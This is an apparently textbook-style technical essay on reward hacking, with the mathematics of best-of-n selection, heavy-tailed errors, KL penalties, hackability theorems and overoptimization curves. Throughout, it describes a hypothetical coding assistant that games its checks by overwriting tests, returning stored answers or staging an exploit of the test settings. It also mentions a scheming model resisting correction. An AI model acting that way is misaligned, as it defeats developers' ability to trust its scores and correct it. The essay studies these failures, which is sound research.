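His second example shows why a nearly correct score may not be good enough when the search is strong. Suppose a search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. In a weak search of ten numbers, the pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. In a strong search of a million numbers, some will be extremely close to each end. Because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is, the pick is almost certainly near 1. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes the pick almost certainly near 0.

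Garrabrant stresses that any optimization, adversarial or not, distorts small probabilities and errors in this way. But a rare flaw that doesn't raise the score, such as deleting the company's live data, can stay rare. The damage a search does therefore depends on how the score's errors are distributed, particularly among the highest scores.

A limit on the largest error would be much more reassuring than a low average. Suppose that the score is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Let $x^*$ be the behaviour in $R$ with the highest value under the intended goal, and $x_{\text{sel}}$ the one with the highest score. Then

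$$u(x_{\text{sel}}) \ge s(x_{\text{sel}}) - \varepsilon \ge s(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the search picked $x_{\text{sel}}$ for having the highest score. The loss from selection is then at most $2\varepsilon$, however extensive the search is. An average error of $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee this. The coding assistant's average error was about 0.0011 before training, but the error for overwriting the tests was 1.

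Ordinary testing rarely establishes a limit of this kind. If a thousand independent attempts contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses catastrophic failures that are too rare for random sampling to detect but can become much more likely when conditions change, such as a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton considers methods that examine a model's internal workings more promising than those that only observe its outputs, but his team's language-model experiments used very small networks of one to four layers.

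Developers can also measure again after the search. Someone who reads a hundred of the assistant's repairs late in training will notice if sixty of them overwrite tests. The argument is only about what an earlier average can show. It gives developers a reason to keep a held-out test and use it late, but it does not imply that every score with a gap will lead to disaster.

### Designing before the facts are in

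Most methods for preventing serious misbehaviour depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how this changes with size. Researchers lack many of those facts, and the ones they have may not hold for later models. Worst-case reasoning lets them work on methods anyway. They propose a training method and try to tell a concrete story in which it fails. The story can be unlikely, but it must be consistent with itself and with everything the researchers know. If they find no inconsistency in the story, they change the method and try again.

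The coding assistant's developers might first propose rewarding code that passes the tests, but the assistant could overwrite the tests. If they locked the test files, its code could recognize the test inputs and return stored answers. If they drew fresh inputs for every run, the code could still fail on a kind of input too rare to appear in the tests. Thinking of these possible failures takes minutes, while finding out which of them real training would produce could take months of experiments.

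This approach can reject an efficient method that would have worked well in practice, and every method may fail in some story. Failing to think of a story is only weak evidence that none exists. Stories can also be wrong. For example, one might involve a model that predicts the world by simulating all of its physics in detail, including the computer the model runs on. No computer can do that, so the story doesn't rule out the design, though a more realistic version might.

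### Whether bad models exist, or how common they are

The story-telling method assumes the worst because a solution to the hardest case also covers easier ones. This reason is easily confused with selection pressure, which is a separate one. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. Something may be optimizing against you. Most of the available options may be bad, so that even a process that isn't working against you will probably pick a bad one. A cryptographer assumes, without believing it, that someone is reading every message, because a method that works under that assumption will work anywhere. A researcher who thinks disaster unlikely may still study bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there. And when a project could fail in a hundred separate ways, each unlikely, it may be worth somebody's time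 to deal with them all.

Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with suggesting that these reasons be divided into two groups. Hostile optimization and a large proportion of bad options are reasons to expect things to go badly. The cryptographer's habit is a reason for choosing what to work on, and it isn't evidence about how likely an eavesdropper is.

Shlegeris then makes an objection that applies directly to the five-step argument. A misaligned AI might work against its developers, so blocking some of its strategies achieves little if it has others. But, he writes, "SGD isn't trying to kill you". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent and works on random batches of examples. Suppose that a few rare models could get through training and cause a catastrophe later. The risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce, not just on whether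 they exist. If half of the possible models are safe, the developers have an even chance of getting a safe one. He says he had confused the two kinds of argument himself until a few days before writing the post.

If he is right, the existence of a gap isn't enough to show that training will end up in it. Someone also has to explain why training would favour the gap over everything else, and such an explanation exists for only some flaws.

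### Flaws that the score registers

In a deliberately simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor $k$:

$$\text{odds after } t \text{ rounds} = k^t \times \text{odds before}$$

The factor is above 1 if the behaviour raises the score, below 1 if it lowers it, and 1 if it makes no difference. The table below gives invented values for three flaws in the coding assistant, each of which initially appears in 0.1% of attempts.

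| Flaw | Effect on the score | Factor $k$ | Share of attempts after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites failing tests | Raises it | 2 | about 51% |
| Writes customers' passwords to a log file | None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Leaves the program unable to start | Lowers it | 0.5 | about 0.0001% |

Shlegeris's objection applies fully to the passwords. The tests pass with or without them, so the score creates no pressure for or against them, and their original frequency is the right concern. Training multiplies the frequency of overwritten tests, so their original frequency is a poor guide. Garrabrant's reasoning applies there, even though nothing in the process is hostile. Much of the dispute arises because one side is thinking about flaws that raise the score and the other about flaws that don't affect it.

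A flaw that the score doesn't register can still be serious, because training does nothing to remove it. One password written to a log file may harm a company more than a year of overwritten tests. Such a flaw can also become more common if it accompanies something that scores well. If shorter code tends to pass more often, and the assistant shortens its code by leaving out security checks, training will reinforce the omission even though no test checks for it. Whether the score registers a flaw therefore depends on everything that tends to come with it.

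A scheming model that behaves exactly as well as an honest one during training scores no higher, so the number of such models matters more than whether one is possible. Unlike a leaked password, however, a scheming model might work against attempts to correct it. A commenter on *Useful does not mean secure* takes roughly this position. On that view, developers need very low failure rates because a random failure could produce an adversary, but no strong adversary is working against their detectors before that happens.

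### Whether security thinking suits machine learning

A broader objection is that computer security is the wrong model for training. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it, and soon it blocks hardly any. A training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time keeps its success rate, because gradient descent does not change its tendencies to defeat the method. Neural networks also tolerate changes that would make a rocket or a cipher fail. Security researchers can usually tell when they have broken a system, while alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result counts as a break. Sensible parents also don't raise a child by trying to prove that the child can never go wrong.

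The strength of the 99% comparison depends on what the figure counts. If it means that 99 out of 100 separate training runs produce a good model, and nobody chooses among them by a score that favours the bad one, the developers face a risk of about 1%. But the 99% might instead count attempts within a single run, with the other 1% exploiting a gap for a high reward. Training will then increase that 1%, and the share of good attempts will soon fall below the 99% measured at the start, much as the security product's figure falls, although nobody has studied the defence.

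Extreme cases can also arise without malice. Linear programming, a standard technique for planning things like factory output, maximizes a weighted sum within fixed limits. Whenever a best plan exists and the permitted region has corners, at least one of the corners is a best plan. A planner who forgot a constraint near that corner will discover the omission quickly, as if someone had been looking for it.

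The objection is right that the practical answer to reward hacking is to stop rewarding bad behaviour. But developers can do this only if their score detects the bad behaviour, and a gap consists of cases where it does not.

*Where does adversarial pressure come from* offers a test for when security thinking is appropriate. If one of your safety assumptions is false and you wish the AI were less powerful, you are in an adversarial situation. For example, developers might delete some dangerous knowledge from the training data, and a capable enough model might use what remains to infer what was deleted. The test identifies an important kind of flaw, one that gets worse as capability grows. But a situation can meet the test without involving an adversary, as when a driver whose brakes have failed wishes for a weaker engine. A false assumption of this kind justifies care about extreme cases,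 but it doesn't show that anything is planning to exploit it.

The objection is most persuasive about the start of training. Large pre-trained models already have a fair idea of what people mean by a request, so they may fix a bug honestly in nearly every attempt before they receive any reward. Training then has far fewer exploits to reinforce than a search from scratch would. This helps less on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts mostly fail and a rare exploit may be the only attempt that gets any reward.

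## How strongly selection exploits an error: the mathematics

If an assistant cheats once in a thousand attempts, how much that matters depends on how many attempts a search compares and how well cheating scores. The easiest search to analyze is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes $n$ answers to one request, a program scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. Developers use this to get better answers from a finished model. It is also a rough approximation of training, which shifts a model towards its higher-scoring answers.

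Write the score of an answer as

$$U = V + E$$

where $V$ is its true value under the intended goal and $E$ is the error. These are the earlier $s(x)$, $u(x)$ and $e(x)$, with capitals because they now vary at random from one answer to the next.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Swapping them would change nothing, so on average each contributes half of any score:

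$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The highest of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 on average, so the winning answer has a true value of about 2.3. If developers could see $V$ directly and pick the answer with the highest $V$, they would get about 3.2. The error removes nearly a third of the possible gain, but the winner is still far better than a random answer, whose average value is 0.

More generally, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that for bell curves with mean 0, the real share of a score is $\text{Var}(V) / (\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(E))$, so more selection always helps in this setting. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, only a tenth of the winning score is real, but the best of 1,000 still has a value of about 1.

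If we add a gap in which, to use invented numbers, 1 answer in 1,000 has $V = -3$ and $E = +20$, each gap answer scores 17. An ordinary answer would have to score 12 standard deviations above average to match that, so a gap answer wins whenever one is among the $n$ answers. The gap adds only 0.02 to the average error, but the chance that the winner comes from it is $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Answers compared | Chance that the winner is in the gap | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
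|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12.4 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 17.0 | −3.0 |

True value peaks at about 1.4 when the developers compare roughly 60 answers. By about 550 answers, the winner is on average no better than an answer picked at random. The score rises throughout the table, so developers who looked only at scores would conclude that comparing more answers kept improving the results.

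### Thin and heavy tails

That gap has a single size. A real score may have errors of many sizes, and then the result depends on how quickly the larger ones become rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for two broad cases. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

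A bell curve is light-tailed. A simple heavy-tailed error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest of a million draws is typically about 4.9 from a standard bell curve and around 1,000 from this heavy-tailed distribution. If true value follows the bell curve and the error follows the heavy-tailed distribution, the highest-scoring of a million answers wins almost entirely because of its error, and its true value is about that of a random answer.

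Kwa and his co-authors state this for a search that accepts any answer scoring at least $t$ and then raises $t$ without limit. Their theorem assumes that $V$ and $E$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean. It needs a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, called subexponential, in which a very large sum of two draws almost always comes from one huge draw. The tail of $V$ must also be thinner than that of $E$ by a sufficient margin. Then

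$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so extreme selection achieves nothing. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If $V$ and $E$ are independent, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit, the same expectation instead grows without bound.

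*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. This is because an answer far above a high threshold almost certainly scored that high through error, while one just above it may have done so partly on merit.

The reassuring result for thin tails depends heavily on the error being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of true value. $V$ follows the standard bell curve, and the score is exact unless $V$ lies between −1 and 1, where it has bell-curve noise with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky noise, because excellent answers are much rarer. The paper gives the limit of true value as 0, but it should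 be 1, because the better answers within the noisy range need less luck to reach a very high score. With either limit, true value levels off at a mediocre level as selection gets stronger.

The gap example also violates independence, because its large error always comes with a value of −3. Selection there therefore yields a below-average value, whereas an independent heavy-tailed error only brings the value back to average. The example also shows that a limit can be a poor guide to practice. Its ordinary scores have no ceiling, so with enough answers an ordinary one would eventually score above 17, but that would take something like $10^{33}$ answers.

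### Why a penalty for drift may not help

Developers often try to limit this kind of damage with a penalty for drift, like the one in DeepSeek's training. The penalty usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Training then maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope the score is fairly accurate for answers like those the starting model gives.

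The weakness of KL divergence is that a rare change adds little to it, however extreme the change's effect on the score. Raising the probability of some set of answers from a tiny $q$ to a small $\alpha$ adds roughly $\alpha \ln(\alpha/q)$. With the heavy-tailed error above, one answer in a million has an error over 1,000, and the average error of such answers is 2,000. A model that gives them 1% of the time raises its expected score by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors over a million, once in every 100,000 attempts, its expected score also rises by about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. By giving answers with even larger errors less often, the model can get the same gain with an arbitrarily small divergence.

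Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed score and extend it to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a model that has barely drifted from the starting model can't have much more true value. So some models combine an enormous score and a negligible penalty with no real improvement. This can't happen when the error follows a bell curve, because extreme answers become rare so quickly that the penalty rises with the size of the error.

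The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and his co-authors think it more likely that score and drift would both keep growing under the usual objective, possibly along with true value. The problem they describe can't arise if the score is light-tailed or has a maximum. They also prove that loosening the penalty makes true value grow without limit if $V$ and $E$ are light-tailed and independent, $V$ has no upper limit, and the score's distribution is continuous.

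A drift penalty can still fail when the tails are thin, if there is a gap. The model that best balances score against penalty gives each answer with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

In the illustration with the gap of 1 in 1,000, a penalty strength of 5 keeps the share of gap answers to about 3%. Halving the strength to 2.5 raises that share to 43%, and lowering it to 1.7 raises it to about 95%. The safe setting is therefore close to a dangerous one, and a developer would need to find the safe one without being able to measure true value directly.

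Kwa and his co-authors examined two small open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly like a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. A search found strings with unusually high scores, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require over 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, at least for these two models and the texts the search could reach. They are much weaker evidence on whether the errors are independent of true value, which the researchers doubt.

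### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, not all of which need an opponent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The bell-curve calculation describes the regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky error, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it is mild. Someone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them, though the discount doesn't change which candidate wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

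In the extremal form, selection reaches cases unlike those where the score was reliable. A wind gauge may work well until the wind exceeds what it was built for, and then read too low. For language models, the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* gives the hypothetical example of raters who like an occasional emoji and training that then fills every answer with emojis. According to *Embedded Agency*, which compares the extremal form to extrapolating beyond the data, the sharp change makes this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

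The causal form occurs when an intervention breaks the link between score and goal. For example, a developer may measure the wind to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Building them can change the link between score and goal even if the measurements were perfect and the theory was correct.

Only the adversarial form requires another agent with goals of its own. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The breeders responded to an existing measure, but an agent that knows which measure the authority will use can also prepare for it in advance, as a scheming model might.

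Overwriting tests can be classed as either causal or adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a teacher who changes the grades, which makes them useless for measuring what pupils have learned. They count this as causal if the teacher is the one using the grades to make decisions, and put it in a different category if the teacher is a separate agent. Similarly, overwriting tests makes the results worthless in either case, but it is adversarial if the coding assistant counts as an agent with its own goal, and causal if the assistant is only part of the developers' system.

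*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises a related objection, that the adversarial form is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically. Its author was less sure of this objection than of the others and later largely accepted the arrangement. The objection still seems right for a model that is a bundle of heuristics, because a broken measure can do the same harm whether or not anyone meant to break it.

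### When nobody can hack a score

A developer might hope to find a score that leaves something out but never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is usually impossible. Their result concerns policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_U(\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ and $J_V(\pi)$ its expected true value. The score is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

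$$J_U(\pi') > J_U(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi') < J_V(\pi)$$

so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score while making things worse.

Suppose the coding assistant can produce a full repair worth 1, a partial repair worth 0.6, or a useless one worth 0, and only the full repair passes the tests. If the assistant must always produce the same kind of repair, the test score is unhackable because it never ranks a worse repair above a better one, although it gives partial and useless repairs the same score. If the assistant can vary its behaviour, the score can rank a much worse policy higher. A policy that always makes a partial repair scores 0 and is worth 0.6, while one that makes a full repair a tenth of the time and a useless one otherwise scores 0.1 and is worth 0.1.

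Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that all the action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in any direction. On such a set, if the score is unhackable and neither the score nor the true value is constant, the two rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Linear functions have flat, parallel contours. If the contours of score and value point in different directions, they cross, and a small step into the wedge between them raises the score while lowering the value.

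Limiting attention to policies within a fixed margin of the top score, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. For a finite list of policies, however, Theorem 2 shows that there is always a score that leaves something out without ever reversing the true order. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom never reverses the true order, but rewarding it for only the attic does, because the score then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

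*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that Theorem 2 needs the extra condition that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. With only two policies of different value, for example, a score can only order them correctly, reverse them or tie them, so no useful simplification is possible. The paper also extends the theory to simulators in which the reward is right but the consequences of actions are wrong. It recovers Theorem 1 as a special case and proves a similar impossibility for simulators. It found no equivalent of Theorem 2, and a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety for simulators. The paper offers a more limited guarantee that tolerates small reversals, if planning in the simulator looks only a short way ahead.

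These theorems assume a finite set of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Their definition of hackability is also very strict, because a single reversed pair makes a score hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to compare those two policies. Reversals count in both directions, so a very good policy with a low score counts against the score as much as a very bad policy with a high one. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition may be too strict, but stress that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects more firmly that the only unhackable scores are the true reward up to scaling, which makes the definition useless for telling reasonable scores from bad ones.

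Comparing fewer policies can keep the definition useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves an unhackability result for just two policies, the one that maximizes the repaired score and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker, but it is close to what a developer needs to know before replacing an old model with a new one. Theorem 1 supports only the first step of the five-step argument, that practical scores have gaps.

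### A low average error can still be expensive

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on answers that the current model gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much protection a low average provides. They measure the average squared error, $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[(U(y) - V(y))^2]$, and compare the chosen answer with those of some better policy $\pi^*$. The shortfall in true value is the regret. How well the starting model covers the better policy's answers is described by

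$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

which is large when the starting model rarely gives those answers. For any method of choosing answers, and for a wide range of $C$, they prove that some combination of true values and scoring errors produces a regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\, \varepsilon^2}$$

For example, suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the starting model gives a particular excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that always gave that answer would have $C = 10{,}000$. If the reward model rates the answer 0 when its value is 1, and is right about everything else, then $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001. The bound for this $C$ and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.25, even though $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01.

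This is a worst-case result, and a particular reward model may do much better. But the result applies to every selection method, so a better search method can't remove the problem without better information about true value.

Best-of-n selection can do as well as any method if the developers choose $n$ well and the starting model gives every good answer often enough. But Huang et al. prove that it gets worse once $n$ passes a critical size.

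Their alternative penalizes drift by the chi-squared divergence, which equals $C - 1$ for the new policy. If the new policy always gives an answer that had a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the KL penalty is 6.9 and the chi-squared penalty is 999. The method randomly rejects candidates to limit how much more common rare answers can become, however many candidates the developers sample. They prove that its regret matches the bound up to constant factors and that its performance stops deteriorating as $n$ grows.

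### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues had already measured a rise and fall similar to that of true value in the gap example. They wanted to track true quality while optimizing a learned score, but human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

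They measured how far optimization had moved a model by $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. For best-of-n selection, $D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, so comparing 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a $d$ of about 2.4. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}} d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

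Here $\alpha$ describes the early benefit and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

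Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality held up for longer. More training data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The larger of the two language models tested started at a higher quality and gained less, but didn't over-optimize noticeably more. The KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

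Regressional error alone can't produce these curves, because in the bell-curve calculation true value never falls as the score rises. Gao and his co-authors attribute the decline mainly to extremal error, in which the search moves to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The tests by Kwa and colleagues also support this explanation. Thin-tailed errors that are independent of true value would not cause a decline, so if OpenAI's reward models had thin tails like the open models Kwa and colleagues tested, their errors probably depended on true value. But OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails.

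The curves are now mainly of historical interest. The language models were small by later standards, and the gold model could have faults that human judges don't share. The researchers considered their models too weak to manipulate a score deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. They calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times during training would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k$ to the final gold score, but they didn't test this.

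In 2025, Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on grade-school mathematics problems, where true quality is whether the answer is correct. As they compared more answers, best-of-n selection first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the reward model's score kept rising. This confirms the general shape without relying on a gold model, though it doesn't test the 2022 formulas. With the chi-squared method, accuracy levelled off instead of falling, so the decline is less inevitable than the earlier curves might suggest.

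### When selection approaches the worst case

Selection was disastrous in the gap example partly because no honest answer could match a score of 17. If the error is 6 instead of 20 and everything else stays the same, gap answers score 3. With 10 answers, the winner still comes from the gap just under 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the chance is less than one in ten million, because the best honest answer now scores about 4.6. Stronger selection therefore filters out errors that honest answers can outscore, but this helps little on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts mostly fail.

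Selection can also exploit a gap only if it appears in the answers. If its starting probability is $p$, it will appear an average of $np$ times in $n$ answers, so a one-in-a-million gap is unlikely to affect selection among a few dozen. Rarity offers less protection in training. In a run with 5.3 million marked answers, like DeepSeek's, such a gap would appear about five times at its starting rate, and training could make it more common each time.

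Selection stays benign when errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to true value, or when the score has a small maximum error. It also stays benign if the developers stop before true value declines, but they need some measure of true value other than the score to know when to stop. Selection approaches the worst case when bad answers have the largest errors and outscore honest work, and the search is long enough to find them.

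Even then, selection differs from sabotage. Suppose there are two equally common gaps that both score 17, one with a value of −3 and the other with a value of −100. A saboteur would pick the second every time, while best-of-n selection is equally likely to pick either. A developer who wants to prepare for the worst that selection can do should therefore look for the most harmful behaviour among those with the highest score:

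$$\max_{x \in M} h(x), \quad \text{where } M = \{x \in R : s(x) = \max_{y \in R} s(y)\}$$

This is a much smaller set to search than everything the model could possibly do, although identifying it requires knowing which behaviours $R$ contains.

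## Which errors training can and cannot find

Training can find only some errors, depending on which behaviours it samples and what affects the score. In reinforcement learning, rare behaviours are hard to find mainly because they may never occur during training. Once training has rewarded one, even a very rare behaviour can quickly become common.

### Sampling and growth

In 200 training steps like DeepSeek's, with 512 answers each, a model produces 102,400 answers. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 in each answer has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once, if nothing raises its probability during those steps. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in a billion, the chance is about 0.01%, and even all 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's run would raise it only to about 0.5%.

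For a rare behaviour, growth is much less of an obstacle than first appearance. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 1,000, like the overwritten tests in the earlier table, becomes more likely than not after its odds double ten times. One that starts at 1 in a billion needs 30 doublings, only three times as many, but it takes a billion answers on average to appear for the first time, or nearly 190 runs as long as DeepSeek's.

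Assuming steady doubling overstates the early growth. When the behaviour appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a training step of 512 answers has only about a 40% chance of including it, and the update can directly reward only answers that were sampled. How strongly the update reinforces a hack also depends on the other answers to the same question. Under DeepSeek's formula, a hack gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one of 16 answers to pass, but only +0.48 if 13 pass. If the other 12 passing answers are genuine repairs, the update reinforces each of them as much as the hack, so the hack may not become more common relative to them.

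A model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so rewarding one behaviour can make similar ones more likely before they have ever occurred. For example, an assistant rewarded for editing one kind of test file may start to edit other kinds. The model has also read programmers' discussions of how to fake a passing test during pre-training, so a trick that random typing would never produce may be fairly likely from the start.

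### Rewarded steps towards a rare exploit

Blind sampling can also miss an exploit that training reaches in stages. Suppose the coding assistant could cheat by opening the test settings file, turning on an option that skips slow tests, and labelling every failing test as slow. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 1 in a billion chance.

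But the early steps may earn reward for reasons unrelated to the exploit. Opening the settings file shows which version of a library the tests use, which helps with honest repairs. About 100 of the 102,400 answers would open it, and training could make that common. Once half of all attempts open the file, about 1 in 2,000 attempts also skips the slow tests, which might raise the score by avoiding time-outs. Once that is common too, the final step would appear within a few thousand attempts. The exploit's probability still has to double about 30 times, but no step requires a one-in-a-billion event.

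Training can find a multi-step exploit gradually only if each step earns reward on its own. In the attack on Needham's protocol, only the last step does. Developers can accidentally create a path to an exploit when they give partial credit or start with easy tasks. A reviewer might see nothing wrong at the early stages, since a step such as opening a settings file is ordinary work.

### Would a planner look for flaws in its own values?

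Some AI designs include a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good an outcome is. An agent can plan with it by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the one whose result has the highest estimate. In a long forum debate, researchers have disagreed about whether safety properties such as an accurate value function must withstand adversarial pressure, here meaning inputs selected to exploit errors.

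One side expects any search over plans to find the flaws in the value function that rates them. The debate's running example is an agent trained to make diamonds, whose value function rates a certain kind of fake as highly as a real diamond. The fakes are much easier to make, so the agent could make far more of them, and a plan to do so gets the highest rating. The planner returns whatever plan the value function rates highest, as best-of-$n$ selection does with samples, so this can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

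The other side points out that training reinforces only what a policy actually did. If the agent earned its rewards by finding real diamonds, the updates strengthened the habits that led to those diamonds. Making fakes takes different steps, which the agent never took in training. It might exploit the flaw by accepting a fake that somebody handed to it, but it would have no particular reason to seek one out, just as a person who wants a million dollars doesn't usually plan to convince himself that he already has it.

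A thought experiment about images supports this side. A program that recognizes faces may give its highest scores to patterns that look meaningless to people, and a search over all possible images could find them. Suppose instead that a generative model trained on photographs of faces draws 10,000 images, and the program keeps the five with the highest scores. Those five would very probably be faces, because the model almost never draws anything else.

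The disagreement is largely about how much a model's learned habits restrict its search. Let $\hat V(h)$ be the estimated value of plan $h$, and let a smaller $T$ mean a stronger search. An idealized planner that considers every plan, and a planner that starts from the model's own proposals, would choose with probabilities

$$P(h) \propto e^{\hat V(h)/T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(h) \propto \pi_0(h)\, e^{\hat V(h)/T}$$

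where $\pi_0(h)$ is the chance that the model proposes $h$ in the first place. Suppose a flawed plan is overrated by 10 points compared with an ordinary plan, which the model proposes nearly every time, while it proposes the flawed one once in a billion times. At $T = 1$, the first planner prefers the flawed plan by about 22,000 to 1, while the second prefers the ordinary plan by about 45,000 to 1. At $T = 0.4$, even the second prefers the flawed plan, by about 72 to 1. Habits therefore protect against a moderate search, but a strong enough search overcomes them.

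Training can also weaken the protection that comes from a pattern being rare. The best of 10,000 images is very unlikely to contain a pattern that the generator draws once in a billion times. But if the developers repeatedly retrained the generator on the highest-scoring images, such patterns could become more common, provided that images partway towards them also scored well. A flaw that has a small effect during training can shape an agent's habits in the same way. If the value function slightly overrates blue diamonds, training will favour blue ones, and an agent that later finds blue paint may use it on diamonds.

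*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) considers a similar problem in alignment methods that use a helper system to train or check the main one. It rates popular methods by whether the main system would have both the ability and the incentive to exploit the helper. It finds some risk in all of them and a high risk in many, though it describes the ratings as subjective. The distinction between ability and incentive is also useful in the forum debate. A flaw in the value function makes exploitation possible, but whether the agent tries to exploit it depends on its training and on how it searches.

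### Is reward what the model wants?

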